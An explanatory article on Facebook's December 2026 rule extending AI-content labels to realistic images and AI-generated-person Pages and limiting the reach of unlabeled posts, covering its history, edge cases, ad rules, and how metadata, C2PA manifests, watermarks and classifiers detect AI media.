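# Facebook's December 2026 rule on labeling AI-generated content and limiting the reach of unlabeled posts

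## What Facebook changed on 2 December 2026, and the labels it had before

Since 2024, Facebook, the social network owned by Meta, has put AI labels on some posts to tell viewers that a picture, video or sound came from an AI tool. Creators add some of these labels, and Meta's software adds others. On 2 December 2026, Facebook widened the range of posts that need a label and began limiting the reach of posts that lack a required one. It announced the change in a creator blog post titled "Evolving our approach to labeling AI-generated content". EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026) reports that the change took effect immediately.

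The announcement has four parts. Realistic still images made with AI now need a label; previously, only realistic video and audio did. When Meta detects a post without a required label, Facebook stops recommending it, meaning that it no longer shows the post to people who don't follow the account. Creators who repeatedly leave labels off can lose recommendations for their whole profile or Page (the public kind of account that businesses, media outlets and public figures use). A Page that regularly features an AI-generated person must carry a new label, "AI-generated Page", or lose reach as well.

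Reports differ on which posts the second part covers. Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook expands AI disclosures*, wrote that the update demotes every post in which Meta detects AI and the creator has not labeled it. But the Facebook sentence he quotes covers only "undisclosed AI-generated content that requires a label". Much AI content doesn't require one, including cartoons and photos with minor AI retouching. EconoTimes also says explicitly that a post isn't penalized merely for being unlabeled AI content. The narrower reading is correct, which matters to anyone who uses AI for illustration.

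When Meta limits an unlabeled post's reach, it notifies the creator, who can add the label or ask for a review to regain that reach. The label itself does not reduce reach, according to Lacsina's *Posting AI images on Facebook or Instagram?*, so Meta is penalizing the failure to disclose AI use rather than the use itself.

### Recommendations, disclosure and removal

A Facebook feed mixes posts from accounts the user follows with posts that Facebook's ranking software picks from other accounts. Followers of a bakery's Page see its videos because they follow it, but someone in another city who has never heard of the bakery may see the same video because the software predicts that they will watch it. Only the second kind of viewing depends on recommendation eligibility, Meta's term for whether a post or account may appear in recommendations. A post that loses eligibility stays online, and the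 account's followers can still see it. This makes no difference to a family photo, but a Page that relies on viewers who don't follow it loses most of its audience.

Posts get AI labels in two ways. In self-disclosure, the creator marks the post as AI-generated when uploading it. In automatic labeling, Meta's software finds a sign of AI in the file, such as a tag written by the image generator, and adds the label without asking the creator. *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels* (Sunnetci, 2026) reports that Instagram admitted in its own announcement that some creators do not disclose and that automated systems miss some AI posts. Under the December rule, detection is now used to catch creators who should have disclosed.

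Neither route removes posts. Removal is a separate, older tool that Meta still uses on posts that break its other rules, whether or not they involve AI. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, stresses that users may still publish realistic AI content if they label it, and she connects this to Meta's heavy investment in AI and the chatbot it has built into both apps. She also doubts that enforcement will work. Some of her evidence is about removal, such as AI videos of physical child abuse that Meta left online. Those cases are grave, but a disclosure rule would not have resolved them, because the videos would have stayed online with a label. Her other examples, AI-made veterans and faith healers passing as real people, are much closer to what the new rule is meant to address.

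### What Instagram announced the same day

Instagram published an entry under the same title on its own creator blog, with an identical passage on notices and reviews. The main rules are also the same: both platforms add realistic images to the labeling rule, keep unlabeled posts out of recommendations, and apply account-level limits to repeat offenders. Bell (2026), in *Meta will start penalizing accounts that don't label 'realistic' AI content*, treated the two as a single Meta policy, which is fair for the rules on individual posts.

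The stated reason is that people who come across something that seems real "want to know whether it was made with AI", as Instagram wrote in a passage that *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes. Instagram offers a review because, it conceded, "our systems may not always get this right".

Two features seem to be available on Instagram but not on Facebook. One is a warning before publication. If a file carries signs of AI, the creator sees a notice in time to add the label before posting. Sunnetci and Estadão's *Meta tem novas regras e rótulos para conteúdos feitos por IA* both place these notices in Instagram and in Edits, Meta's video-editing app. EconoTimes mentions them without naming an app. Going by the more specific accounts, a Facebook creator may get no early warning and may first learn of the problem after the post has lost reach.

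The other is a label, "Captured with a camera", for pictures and videos that Instagram can verify as camera recordings. They still qualify if they have been cropped or had their brightness changed. According to InternetUA's *Facebook та Instagram каратимуть за прихований ШІ* (2026), the label will apply first to photos people take inside the app and later to photos from other apps. The same article reports that AI posts in general will now be labeled "AI content" instead of "AI info".

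The Page label is Facebook's own addition and replaces "AI creator". Harrison Dupré quotes Meta as saying that people should know when a Page features "an AI-generated person rather than a real one". Pages that add the label voluntarily keep their reach. Estadão reports that Pages that need the label but lack it get a notification and can check whether they are still eligible for recommendations.

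### From removal to labels, 2020 to 2024

Facebook's first rule on AI-made media, the manipulated media policy of January 2020, banned some videos instead of labeling them. It applied to videos that AI had created or altered to make a person appear to say words they never said, except parody and satire. It did not cover photos, audio, or videos altered without AI.

A post from May 2023 showed a problem with this policy. ExtremeTech reports that a Facebook user uploaded a seven-second altered video of President Joe Biden. The original footage, from October 2022, showed him putting an "I Voted" sticker on his adult granddaughter and kissing her cheek. The altered version looped the moment so that he seemed to touch her breast repeatedly, and the caption called him a pedophile. Meta left the video up. The policy covered only things people had not said, and this video, which was edited without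 AI, showed Biden doing something he had not done.

The case went to the Oversight Board, which Meta set up and funds to review its moderation decisions independently. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its policy advice does not. In February 2024 the Board agreed that the post broke no rule, but it called Meta's manipulated media rule incoherent because it covered faked speech and not faked actions, such as groping. It advised Meta to cover audio as well as video, and actions as well as speech, regardless of the editing tool used. It also advised Meta to label manipulated media that breaks no other rule instead of removing it.

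Meta was already working on new labels, and the day after the ruling it announced that it would label AI images on its apps whenever its software found industry-standard signs of AI in the file. It would require people to disclose AI video and audio themselves, because the tools that made those were not yet embedding such signs on the same scale. This is why Facebook's later rules required creators to disclose a realistic AI video but not a realistic AI photograph, which Meta expected to detect itself.

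Meta formally answered the Board in April 2024 in its *Approach to Labeling AI-Generated Content and Manipulated Media*. The company agreed that its approach was too narrow and explained that when it wrote the policy "realistic AI-generated content was rare". It also cited its own opinion research among more than 23,000 people in 13 countries, 82% of whom favored warning labels on AI content that shows people saying things they did not say. This result is less informative about support for labeling AI content that doesn't involve fake speech, such as a picture of a sunset. Meta said it would begin labeling in May and, in July, stop removing videos solely under the 2020 policy. It reserved the right to add a more prominent label to content with a particularly high risk of deceiving the public on an important matter.

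The label that appeared in May read "Made with AI". Social Media Today had reported in April that Meta would add it to posts when it detected industry-standard signs of AI in an image or when people disclosed that they had used AI. In a report on the disclosure requirement coming into force, the outlet showed AI pictures of drowning children and of unlikely creations in remote villages that had collected hundreds of thousands of likes and comments on Facebook from users who apparently thought they were real. Social Media Today worried that people who had missed the errors in the pictures would also miss the small new tags. It also described how spammers use AI images to build up a Page's following and then sell the Page.

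The loudest complaints about "Made with AI" came from photographers. Meta put the label on any image whose file carried an AI tag, and editing programs such as Adobe Photoshop added that tag even after a small adjustment. A photographer who had retouched a real picture therefore got the same label as someone who had generated one from a prompt. PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024) describes an outcry and a label that caused more confusion than it cleared up. In July Meta changed the wording to the vaguer "AI info" but kept applying it to the same images. It didn't separate the two groups until September, when it kept a visible label on AI-generated content and moved the label for content merely edited with AI into the post's menu.

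By the autumn of 2024, Meta had backed down twice, first by changing a label that was worded too bluntly and then by no longer showing the label on edited photos. The exemption for minor edits in the December 2026 rule comes from that dispute.

### The Oversight Board on labels that Meta did not apply

After Meta began labeling manipulated content instead of removing it, the Board criticized the company for failing to apply the labels. In 2025 the Board reviewed an audio clip, posted shortly before an election in Iraqi Kurdistan, in which two politicians seemed to be planning to rig the vote. The clip was probably manipulated, and Meta had not labeled it. The Board required Meta to label the post and recommended that it put the same label on every copy of the audio. Later that year the Board reviewed a video that passed off footage of a protest in Serbia as a march in the Netherlands for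 Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines. The Board held that Meta could leave the video up but should have given it the "High-Risk" label, one of the more prominent notices that the company had promised in 2024.

The Oversight Board (2026) found that a post about the war between Israel and Iran posed "a material risk of misleading the public" on an important matter, which is close to the threshold Meta had set for a more prominent label. The Board saw obvious signs of deception and questioned Meta about the accounts behind the Page. Meta then disabled three of them for engagement abuse and inauthenticity, which also removed the Page and the post. Until then, the missing label had not stopped the Page from being eligible to earn money through Stars, a program in which viewers pay creators.

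Meta's *Labeling AI Content*, a page on its transparency site, gives the number of posts with the "AI info" label on Facebook, Instagram and Threads as evidence of progress on one of the Board's recommendations. The count excludes advertisements and includes only labels with some user activity, such as a label appearing on someone's screen or a user clicking on it to learn more. This is a reasonable way to measure how many labels reach people, but it doesn't measure how many AI posts went unlabeled, which is the problem the Board repeatedly encountered.

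### Labels for whole accounts

In May 2026 Instagram began testing a voluntary "AI creator" label, which creators who posted mostly AI content could add to their profile and posts. An account that wanted to pass off an invented person as real had no reason to opt in. According to MediaPost's *Instagram Unveils New 'AI Creator' Account Label*, the label had no effect on recommendations, and posts that already had the "AI info" label showed only that one. Hypebeast's *Instagram Is Testing Voluntary "AI Creator" Labels* noted that the test came while the Oversight Board was criticizing Meta's handling of deepfakes and watchdogs were attacking voluntary disclosure as too weak for high-risk material.

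On 31 August 2026, Instagram renamed the label "AI-generated profile" and announced that it would limit the reach of profiles that needed the label and did not carry it. Android Central's *Instagram's new label for AI-generated profiles is on the way now* quotes the company on users' complaints about following someone who seemed human, "only to find out later that the person featured is AI-generated". An account that lost reach could add the label or appeal.

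The new name also changed who the label was for. Any artist who relied on AI could fit the label "AI creator", but "AI-generated profile" describes the person on screen, and Instagram stated that it does not apply to people who merely use AI tools in their creative process. TechRepublic's *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real* (2026) accordingly presented the policy as one about synthetic influencers. Bell's *Instagram will demote AI-generated influencers if they don't clearly label their account* (2026) pointed out on the day that Instagram was not cracking down on other kinds of AI slop, or cheap AI content made in bulk.

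In its December announcement, Facebook adopted this August rule for Pages almost unchanged, including the form of the new name. The penalty for individual posts is broader because it also applies to accounts that don't feature an invented person.

### What a missing label cost before

When Meta announced the disclosure requirement in February 2024, it warned that it might penalize people who ignored it. In the spring of 2026, Meta still warned on a help page that "there may be penalties for content shared without a label when it is required", but it did not name the penalties there. Its examples of content that needed a label included a realistic video of people walking around an outdoor market and a song with AI-generated vocals. Its examples of content that didn't need one included an image of a person riding a bull, and Meta explained that it does not require a label for images.

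The older rule threatened vague penalties and did not require creators to disclose photorealistic AI images. When Meta detected AI in a picture, its stated response was to add a label itself. Now the creator can lose recommendations, and the remedies are to disclose the use of AI or win a review. Meta has also dropped its 2024 assumption that it could leave images to its software. On 1 December, a Facebook Page could post a photorealistic AI picture of a drowning child without saying how it was made and break no disclosure rule. Since 2 December, Facebook can stop recommending the same picture to people who don't follow the Page, and if the Page repeatedly posts such pictures without disclosure, Facebook can stop recommending everything it posts.

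## Which posts and Pages must carry an AI label

Whether a post needs an AI label depends on how real it looks or sounds. Pictures on Instagram need one if someone "could reasonably mistake AI-generated content for a real photo", according to KBY Technologies' *Instagram AI Label Rules*. EconoTimes describes the same test for video and audio, which need a label if viewers could reasonably take them for real recordings. KBY Technologies also reports that Meta's policy page applies the rule to Facebook, Instagram and Threads and names no country, so creators in London and Chicago have the same duty.

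The creator's intentions don't matter under this test. Someone who posts an AI-made picture of a mountain lake because it is pretty must label it if viewers could reasonably take it for a photo, even if no one does. But a picture doesn't need a label just because an unusually credulous viewer might believe it, since that mistake wouldn't be reasonable. Deciding which mistakes are reasonable takes judgment, and KBY Technologies expects disputes over the wording within weeks.

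A post therefore needs a label only if AI made it and it could pass for real. Software can check the first condition much more easily than the second. An image generator can write a tag into the file, but it writes the same tag into a cartoon fox and a fake photo of a flooded street, so Meta has to judge realism separately. Some press coverage leaves out the realism condition, including Hutchinson's coverage of Facebook. In his article on the Instagram announcement, Hutchinson also wrote that Instagram already required a label on anything generated with AI, which was not true of images.

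### The earlier rule, in the help page of spring 2026

Under the earlier rule, described on a Meta help page that was current in the spring of 2026, creators had to label "photorealistic video or realistic-sounding audio" that was digitally created or altered. Such a recording of two people talking needed a label, but a cartoon-style video of a landscape did not.

Meta's other example of something that needed no label, the image of a person riding a bull, was exempt only because it was an image. The scene itself is believable, since people ride bulls at rodeos. A realistic AI video of the same ride would have needed a label, and since 2 December a realistic AI picture of it needs one too. The cartoon landscape is still exempt.

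The new requirement appears to be narrower than the old one in one respect. The 2026 help page, like Instagram's from 2024, covered digitally altered media, "including with AI", so a creator who faked a realistic video in ordinary editing software had to put an AI label on it. The December announcements are about AI-generated content. If Meta has dropped the older wording, a convincing fake made with conventional visual effects no longer needs a label, and neither would the looped video of President Biden from 2023, which involved no AI.

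### Minor edits and stylized work

Meta doesn't require labels on posts with only minor AI edits or on clearly stylized work, such as cartoons and animation. According to KBY Technologies, Meta's examples of minor edits are beauty filters, background blur and color correction.

The exemption for stylized work adds little to the test, because hardly anyone mistakes a cartoon for a photo. Harrison Dupré's example of stylized work is the AI-animated microdramas about cruel and messy fruits then spreading on social media. The exemption for minor edits matters more. A portrait with a blurred background is still a real photo and looks like one, so without the exemption, anyone whose phone blurred the background might have to declare it. Photographers had objected to exactly this in 2024.

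Blur and color correction change how a picture looks without changing what is in it. Beauty filters fit that description less well, because a strong one can narrow a jaw or make someone look ten years younger, which may mislead viewers about the person's face. Meta exempts beauty filters anyway, so it evidently allows some misleading edits when they are common enough. That makes it harder to predict how Meta will treat edits that aren't among its examples.

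An exempt post, such as a cartoon, can still get a label. Meta explained on the spring help page that its systems might label an image if they detected AI in it, even if the creator didn't have to disclose it. Meta also said it might automatically label or visibly watermark anything people made with its own AI tools.

### Objects added to real photos, and restored photos

If someone uses an AI tool to add a bear to a real photo of their back garden, viewers could easily believe the bear was there, even though most of the picture is genuine. The label exists to prevent that kind of mistake. Adding a bear is also very different from blurring the background. KBY Technologies advises creators to label any realistic image that they made or "substantially edited" with AI, and by that advice the garden photo needs a label.

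Smaller changes are harder to classify. Meta's three examples are all mild, so they don't show where an edit stops being minor. Adding a bird to an empty sky or erasing a lamppost is probably fine. Erasing a former husband from a group photo, however, changes what the picture records, even if the AI tool only had to fill in a patch of wall. The number of altered pixels is therefore a poor guide. A better test would be whether a viewer would draw a different conclusion about what happened in front of the camera. But Meta's examples don't commit the company to that test, and the beauty filters count against it.

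It isn't clear whether a label in the post's options menu would satisfy the December rule. In the spring, Meta was still putting the label there for content that was only edited, and the garden photo would probably carry a signal marking it as edited. Meta could then treat the bear as a serious enough edit to require disclosure while its software put the disclosure in that menu. A creator who wants to be safe can add the label by hand.

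Meta's wording is least helpful for restored family photos. Evening out the faded tones of a 1940s wedding portrait is color correction, which is exempt, and repairing a scratch across the wallpaper seems minor too. But restoration tools also rebuild faces from a few blurred pixels, and the resulting eyes and mouth are partly guesswork. Adding color to a black-and-white print means guessing the color of the bride's flowers. Relatives would take the result for a real photo of their grandmother, so it seems to meet the test. They would also be right about nearly everything that matters, since she did exist, did marry and looked more or less like that.

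Ordinary restoration probably counts as a minor edit, while a face that the software has largely invented probably does not, but Meta would have to confirm this. Animating the portrait so that the grandmother smiles and turns her head is a much clearer case. That produces a realistic video of something no camera recorded, and creators have had to label such videos since 2024.

### AI voices and AI songs

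The December rule left the labeling requirement for realistic AI-generated audio in place, so the old help page remains most useful for audio. Meta listed "a reel narrated with a realistic AI-generated voiceover" as needing a label, a reel being a short video. A creator who films a real hike and has a realistic AI voice describe it must therefore label the video, even though all the footage is authentic.

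The word "realistic" limits this. A robotic text-to-speech voice that nobody would mistake for a human should not need a label, although Meta's examples don't include one. As synthetic voices improve, fewer will be exempt. A creator who keeps using the same narration tool could come under the rule because its maker released a more realistic voice.

A song with AI-generated vocals also needs a label, since Meta named it as an example. Meta did not mention instrumental music. A listener could mistake an AI-generated piano piece for a recording of a pianist, so the test would cover it if applied literally, but Meta may only have had voices in mind. The examples also don't settle whether a creator must label a post that sets real holiday photos to somebody else's AI song. The post contains realistic AI audio, so it seems to need a label, but the person posting it may not know that the vocals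 are AI-generated.

### Impossible scenes and satire

An AI picture of a cat flying a passenger jet can have perfect lighting, fur and reflections, making it photorealistic rather than stylized like a cartoon. But no reasonable person would believe the cat was flying the plane. Does the need for a label depend on how realistic the picture looks or on whether people would believe it?

The wording of the test favors the second. The old help page used "photorealistic", which describes the picture, while "reasonably mistake" concerns what a viewer would believe. According to Sunnetci, the new rule combines them by requiring creators to disclose photorealistic images that users could reasonably mistake for authentic ones. On that account, the cat needs no label because it meets only one of the two conditions. Harrison Dupré likewise reports that Instagram won't act against content that is obviously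 not real, although the fruit dramas she covers are animated and would be exempt for that reason alone.

Relying heavily on this exception would be unwise. The AI pictures of remote villages that apparently fooled many Facebook users also showed unlikely things. A scene that seems ridiculous to someone who looks at AI images every day may seem merely remarkable to someone who doesn't. If Meta judges reasonableness by its actual users, many "impossible" scenes will need a label, possibly including a house carved out of a single giant pumpkin, though not the flying cat.

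Satire has no exemption of its own, although Facebook's 2020 manipulated media policy gave it one. A satirist who broke that policy lost the video, whereas one who leaves off a label under the new rule loses reach and can get it back. A realistic AI video of a prime minister announcing a tax on dogs needs a label if viewers could mistake it for a real speech, but an AI caricature with an enormous head doesn't.

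The reported wording doesn't settle whether Meta will consider the Page and caption when it judges a video. If the dog-tax video appears on a Page with "satire" in its name, under a caption that makes the joke plain, the Page's followers will know it isn't real. But Facebook also recommends videos to people who have never heard of the Page, and some of them will watch without reading the caption. Since the penalty concerns recommendations, it would make sense for Meta to judge the video by itself. Satirists may dislike that, because a label gives away the joke before it starts.

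### Posts written by AI

The rule covers images, video and audio, but not writing. Someone who has a chatbot compose a birthday message, a political rant or an invented story about a sick child does not have to disclose it. If they illustrate the story with a realistic AI picture of the child, only the picture needs a label. An AI-generated photo of a handwritten letter also needs one, because it is an image that viewers could reasonably mistake for a photo of a real letter.

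Facebook places the label at the top of the whole post, so readers can't easily tell that it doesn't refer to the text. In *Facebook's AI Content Label Tells Us Almost Nothing*, communication consultant Sia Papageorgiou describes seeing "AI content" above a friend's post about his cousin's death, which included a real photograph. She wondered whether she was meant to doubt the photo, the message or both. She looked through Meta's published approach and found nothing to suggest that a post's text triggers the label.

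When Papageorgiou clicked on the label, Facebook explained that "content in this post may have been created with AI". A second post she saw had five family photographs from a holiday in Mykonos and a single label that did not indicate which picture had triggered it. One realistic AI image in an album can therefore cast doubt on the real photos and text a creator posts with it. Posting the AI image separately would avoid that.

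### Ads have their own rules

Everything above covers organic content, Meta's term for posts that nobody has paid to promote. Ads have separate rules, and for most of them Meta does the labeling and doesn't require the advertiser to disclose anything.

Meta began labeling ads in 2024, at first only those made with its own generative tools. Pavón (2025), in *Expanding GenAI Transparency for Meta's Ads Products*, explained where the label went. An ad with no significant AI edit and no photorealistic AI human got no label. A significantly edited ad got one either in the three-dot menu or next to the word "Sponsored". If the tools had added a photorealistic AI human, the label had to appear next to "Sponsored", where people could see it without opening the menu.

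In June 2026 Meta began moving this information to a new screen called "About this ad", reached through the three-dot menu. At the same time, Pavón announced that Meta would start detecting ads made with other companies' AI tools. By July the rules for advertisers reflected both changes. Social Media Today reported that Meta would automatically apply "AI info" to an ad if the advertiser had made or substantially changed it with Meta's tools for generating images and backgrounds or adding animation. Meta would also apply the label when it found metadata from an outside tool such as Photoshop or DALL-E.

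On its help page for ads, Meta exempts minor changes such as resizing and color correction, much as it does for posts. It says the label will "sometimes" also appear next to "Sponsored", but doesn't repeat its 2025 commitment about photorealistic humans. The rollout has been uneven. In July, the section on labeling on Meta's British help page still mentioned only Meta's own tools.

A hobbyist who shares a realistic AI picture of a kitchen has to label it, and the label appears on the post. A furniture company that pays to show the same picture to a million people has no general duty to disclose it, and if Meta detects the AI, viewers may have to open a menu to find out. One would expect a stricter rule for the company, since it is trying to sell something. The help pages for posts and ads don't explain which rule applies to a post that a creator publishes normally and later pays to promote,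 so the obvious precaution is to label it at the start.

Political advertising is the exception. Fortune (2023) reported that advertisers must disclose when an ad about a social issue, an election or a candidate contains a realistic image of a person or event that they have altered with AI. Resizing or sharpening an image doesn't count. Meta said it would record the use of AI in its public ad library and remove ads that broke the policy, which is a harsher penalty than an ordinary creator faces for leaving off a label. The disclosure rule still applies and also covers video and audio, according to Meta's help page.

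### Pages built around an AI-generated person

A Page that regularly posts content featuring an AI-generated person must carry the "AI-generated Page" label, which replaced the "AI creator" label.

Facebook adopted this from the rule Instagram announced on 31 August for what Instagram now calls AI-generated profiles. Outlook Business' *Instagram's New AI Rule* describes how the Instagram rule works. Creators choose the label in their profile settings, and Instagram then shows it on the profile and beside any post that doesn't already have an AI label. If Instagram detects an AI-generated person on an account without the profile label, it notifies the account, and the owner can check the account's standing on the Account Status page.

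A real person who uses AI tools doesn't have to label their Page. For example, a cook who appears in her own videos doesn't need a Page label, even if she makes every picture for her recipes with AI. She still has to label each realistic picture, because the duties for posts and Pages are separate.

Suppose a fitness coach trains an AI model on his own face and voice and has this digital double present all his videos. Each video could pass for a real recording, so each needs an AI label. It is less clear whether his Page needs one. Facebook means the Page label for Pages that show an AI-generated person instead of a real one. The person on screen is AI-generated in that no camera filmed him, but the coach is real. His followers also wouldn't have the complaint that led to Instagram's August rule, although they might have a different one if they believed the coach himself was talking to them.

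The rule's wording gives the coach a fair argument that his Page is exempt, but the argument gets weaker the less he has to do with what the double says. If he writes the scripts, the double is close to an elaborate filter, but if a chatbot writes them and he never watches the videos, they contain very little of him except his face. Meta's distinction between an AI-generated person and a real one wasn't designed for AI doubles of real people.

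A Page that posts only AI-made cottages, beaches and snowy streets features no person, so it needs no Page label, even if AI made everything on it. Each realistic scene still needs its own label. A few strangers in the background shouldn't make a Page label necessary, since the Page doesn't really feature them. An AI narrator might, because followers can become attached to a voice, but the reported wording doesn't make clear whether a voice alone counts as an AI-generated person.

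Many of the Pages that have caused trouble on Facebook fall between these cases. They post an AI-made veteran one day and an AI-made faith healer the next, so there is no single invented person whom people could think they were following. Hutchinson describes the rule as covering Pages that regularly post content featuring an AI-generated person, which, read literally, includes a Page with a different invented person every day. The August rule, however, was about accounts that pretend to be somebody, and a Page that keeps changing its invented people doesn't do that. The literal reading seems better, because people who send their sympathy to a nonexistent veteran have made much the same mistake as people who follow a nonexistent model. Meta has to decide how often a Page can post invented people before it counts as doing so "regularly".

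## How Meta detects AI-generated content

Suppose someone uses an AI image generator to make a phone photo of a flooded high street and posts it on a Facebook Page without a label. The picture needs one because it looks real. Whether Meta notices depends largely on what the file contains when it reaches Facebook. The generator may have added provenance metadata, which records where the picture came from, or hidden a watermark in the pixels. If it did neither, Meta can only examine the picture itself.

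### The source field in the file

An image file can store text fields alongside the picture, such as the date, camera model and caption. Newspapers and photo agencies have for decades used a standard set of these fields, called IPTC metadata after the news industry standards body that maintains it. One field, Digital Source Type, records how an image was made. Its value comes from a fixed list, so software can read it without interpreting it. Four of the values matter for a picture like the flooded street.

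| Value | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| trainedAlgorithmicMedia | A generative AI model made the image | The flooded street, made from a prompt |
| compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | Someone changed an existing image with generative AI | A real photo of the dry street with AI-made water added |
| computationalCapture | A camera combined several exposures into one photo | A real flood, photographed with a recent phone |
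| digitalCapture | A camera recorded the image directly | A real flood, photographed with an ordinary digital camera |

Google's Pixel 10 phone uses two of these values. As IPTC explains, the phone marks every photo from its camera as a computational capture and changes the value to "Edited using Generative AI" if the owner alters the picture with the phone's AI tools.

That second value covers a wide range of changes. Meta gives the example of an editing tool that uses AI to change an image's size or color, which may leave a signal in the file that someone edited it with AI. A resized holiday photo and a photo of a dry street edited to show three feet of water could therefore carry the same value, although the December rule treats them very differently. Meta can tell from the value that an AI tool changed the picture, but not whether the change was minor.

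Meta AI, the company's own generator, writes the source type into XMP, the part of the file where editing programs usually store such text, according to IPTC. The value is unprotected there, so anyone with a free metadata editor can delete it from an AI-generated image or add it to a real photo.

### The signed record: C2PA

OpenAI and Google use the same IPTC vocabulary but put it inside a C2PA manifest, which is much harder to alter without being noticed. C2PA is the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry group that wrote the standard. A manifest is a package of data, normally embedded in the image file, that contains assertions, a claim and a signature.

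The assertions are individual statements about the file. For the flooded street, one assertion would record that a program created the image and give the source type as trainedAlgorithmicMedia. Another would contain a hash of the image data, which is a short string that software calculates from the file's bytes. Changing even one byte produces a different string. If someone later crops the picture in an editor that supports C2PA, the editor can add a second manifest to the file that records the crop and refers back to the first.

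The claim lists the assertions with a hash of each one. The company that runs the generator signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that only the company should have. It also attaches a certificate, issued by an outside authority, that links the matching public key to the company's name.

To check the manifest, a program first uses the public key to confirm that the signature fits the claim. It then checks that the certificate comes from a trusted authority. Finally, it recalculates the hash of each assertion and then of the image. If everything matches, whoever holds the company's key signed these assertions about this exact image, and nobody has changed the assertions or the image since.

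A valid signature doesn't prove that the manifest's statements are true. A dishonest company could sign a false statement, and anyone with a stolen key could sign anything. The manifest also doesn't cover the caption, so a photo of a 2019 flood remains properly signed when someone posts it as last night's flood.

Reading manifests takes a platform more work than looking up one field. IPTC notes that OpenAI and Google follow different versions of the C2PA specification, so software that handles one company's manifests may miss the other's. IPTC recommends that generators write the source type in both the manifest and the ordinary metadata to give platforms the best chance of finding it.

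### What survives saving and uploading

Downloading a picture usually copies the file exactly, including its metadata. Instagram relied on this when it promised, on its old help page, to label images that people made with Meta's AI tools, downloaded and then uploaded again.

An AI-generated image loses its generator's metadata when software builds a new file from it. A screenshot is the simplest case. The phone saves the colors on its screen as a new image, which looks the same but has the phone's own metadata and none of the generator's.

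Re-encoding has a similar effect. When a chat app shrinks a picture to send it faster, it unpacks the original into pixels, compresses them again and writes a new file. The old metadata carries over only if the app is programmed to copy it, and many apps deliberately discard it because it can include the location of someone's home. Even if the app copies a C2PA manifest, the image data has changed, so the hash no longer matches and the check fails. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) warns that C2PA metadata often disappears when people edit or upload images.

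Facebook compresses pictures too, but it can read the metadata in the original upload first, so the losses that matter for detection happen before the upload. An AI-generated picture of a flooded street probably still has its metadata if someone posts it to Facebook directly from the generator, but probably doesn't if people have been sharing it in neighborhood chat groups for a week. A Page that makes money from fake disasters can also remove the metadata by posting screenshots. Metadata therefore works best on people who aren't trying to hide anything, including those who didn't know they had to add a label.

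The C2PA standard partly addresses this. A company can keep a copy of the manifest in an online database and place a watermark in the picture that points to the copy. Software that can read the watermark can then recover the missing manifest.

### Watermarks

A watermark survives a screenshot much better than metadata does because it is part of the picture. Many systems use two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder, which engineers train together. The encoder hides a message, for example 48 ones and zeros, in an image by shifting the color of many pixels too slightly for people to notice. The decoder tries to recover the message from the altered image. During training, engineers crop, blur and compress the images between those two steps, which pushes the encoder toward patterns that withstand such damage.

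The detector compares the 48 bits it recovers from an uploaded picture with the expected message. In a picture with no watermark, each bit has an even chance of matching, so about 24 will match. If the detector requires at least 41 matches, an unmarked picture has about a one in 3.2 million chance of passing, assuming the bits behave like independent coin tosses. A marked picture can still pass if compression corrupts up to seven bits. Audio watermarks work on the same principle, except that the encoder makes tiny changes to the sound.

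This is also why a detector recognizes only the watermarks it was designed to read. Another company's encoder hides its message in a different pattern, which this decoder was not trained to read. If an image of a flooded street carried that company's watermark, the decoder would find roughly 24 matching bits, just as it would in an ordinary photo. "No watermark found" therefore means only that one particular watermark is missing or too damaged to read.

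EBU Spotlight, a European Broadcasting Union publication, explains that anyone can check a picture for SynthID, Google's watermark, by uploading it to the Gemini chatbot and asking whether AI made it. Google also offers a separate detector to journalists and early testers, and OpenAI released a verification tool in 2026. A reader can try these one after another, but Facebook would have to build each detector into the system that handles its uploads. RMIT points out that even rules requiring AI companies to provide detection tools don't guarantee that platforms will use all of them.

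AI companies also have a reason to be careful about sharing their detectors, because someone with unlimited use of one can alter a picture slightly, test it and repeat until the detector no longer finds the mark. EBU Spotlight reports that internet users have already made tools that they say remove SynthID.

### Classifiers

If the picture of the flooded street has no metadata and no readable watermark, the remaining evidence is in the image itself. A classifier is a model that engineers train on a large collection of real and AI-made images until it learns the statistical differences between them. Some differences are visible, such as garbled letters on a shop sign, but many are faint regularities in texture and noise that no person would spot.

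For each new image, the classifier produces a score, often between 0 and 1, that is higher the more closely the image resembles the AI-made examples. A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that AI made the image only if engineers have checked the scores against images of known origin and adjusted them to fit. The company also has to choose a threshold above which it treats an image as AI-generated.

In a hypothetical example, Facebook runs a classifier on 100,000 pictures, of which 10,000 are AI-made. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier might catch 9,500 of the AI pictures but also flag 1,800 of the 90,000 real photos. With a threshold of 0.95, it might flag only 45 real photos but catch just 6,000 of the AI pictures. Engineers can improve the classifier, but for any given version, raising the threshold to reduce false positives also increases false negatives.

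A company could reasonably set a lower threshold for labeling a post than for limiting its reach, since wrongly limiting reach harms the creator more than wrongly adding a label. It would also need to keep retraining its classifier, because one trained on images from last year's generators may give a low score to a picture from a new one. Heavy compression can also erase the faint traces the classifier depends on.

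### What Meta confirms using

Meta has been most specific about its use of metadata. In February 2024, it announced that it was building tools to detect AI markers that follow the C2PA and IPTC standards. That July, after photographers complained about labels on retouched photos, it said that an important part of its approach was relying on "industry-standard indicators that other companies include in content created using their tools". PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024) reproduces the statement. The help page from spring 2026 describes the same method.

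Instagram may not read both of the standards Meta planned to support. In March 2026 Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, tested how platforms handled AI-made posts. From the results, IPTC concluded that Instagram seemed to read the plain IPTC field but not C2PA manifests. If so, Instagram could have labeled an image of a flooded street made with Meta AI that spring but missed the same scene made with OpenAI's or Google's tools, even with the manifest intact. However, *Instagram's Optional AI Labels Are Worse Than No Labels at All*, a commentary on the photography site Fstoppers, lists C2PA credentials among the signals behind Instagram's automatic labels. IPTC's conclusion has the advantage of resting on test results, but it is an inference from outside Meta, which may have changed its software since March.

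There is less evidence about whether Meta checks for watermarks. In 2024 Meta said that it puts invisible watermarks and metadata in photorealistic images from Meta AI, so it presumably checks for those watermarks. But its spring help page mentions only visible watermarks and doesn't say whether Meta reads invisible ones from Google or anyone else.

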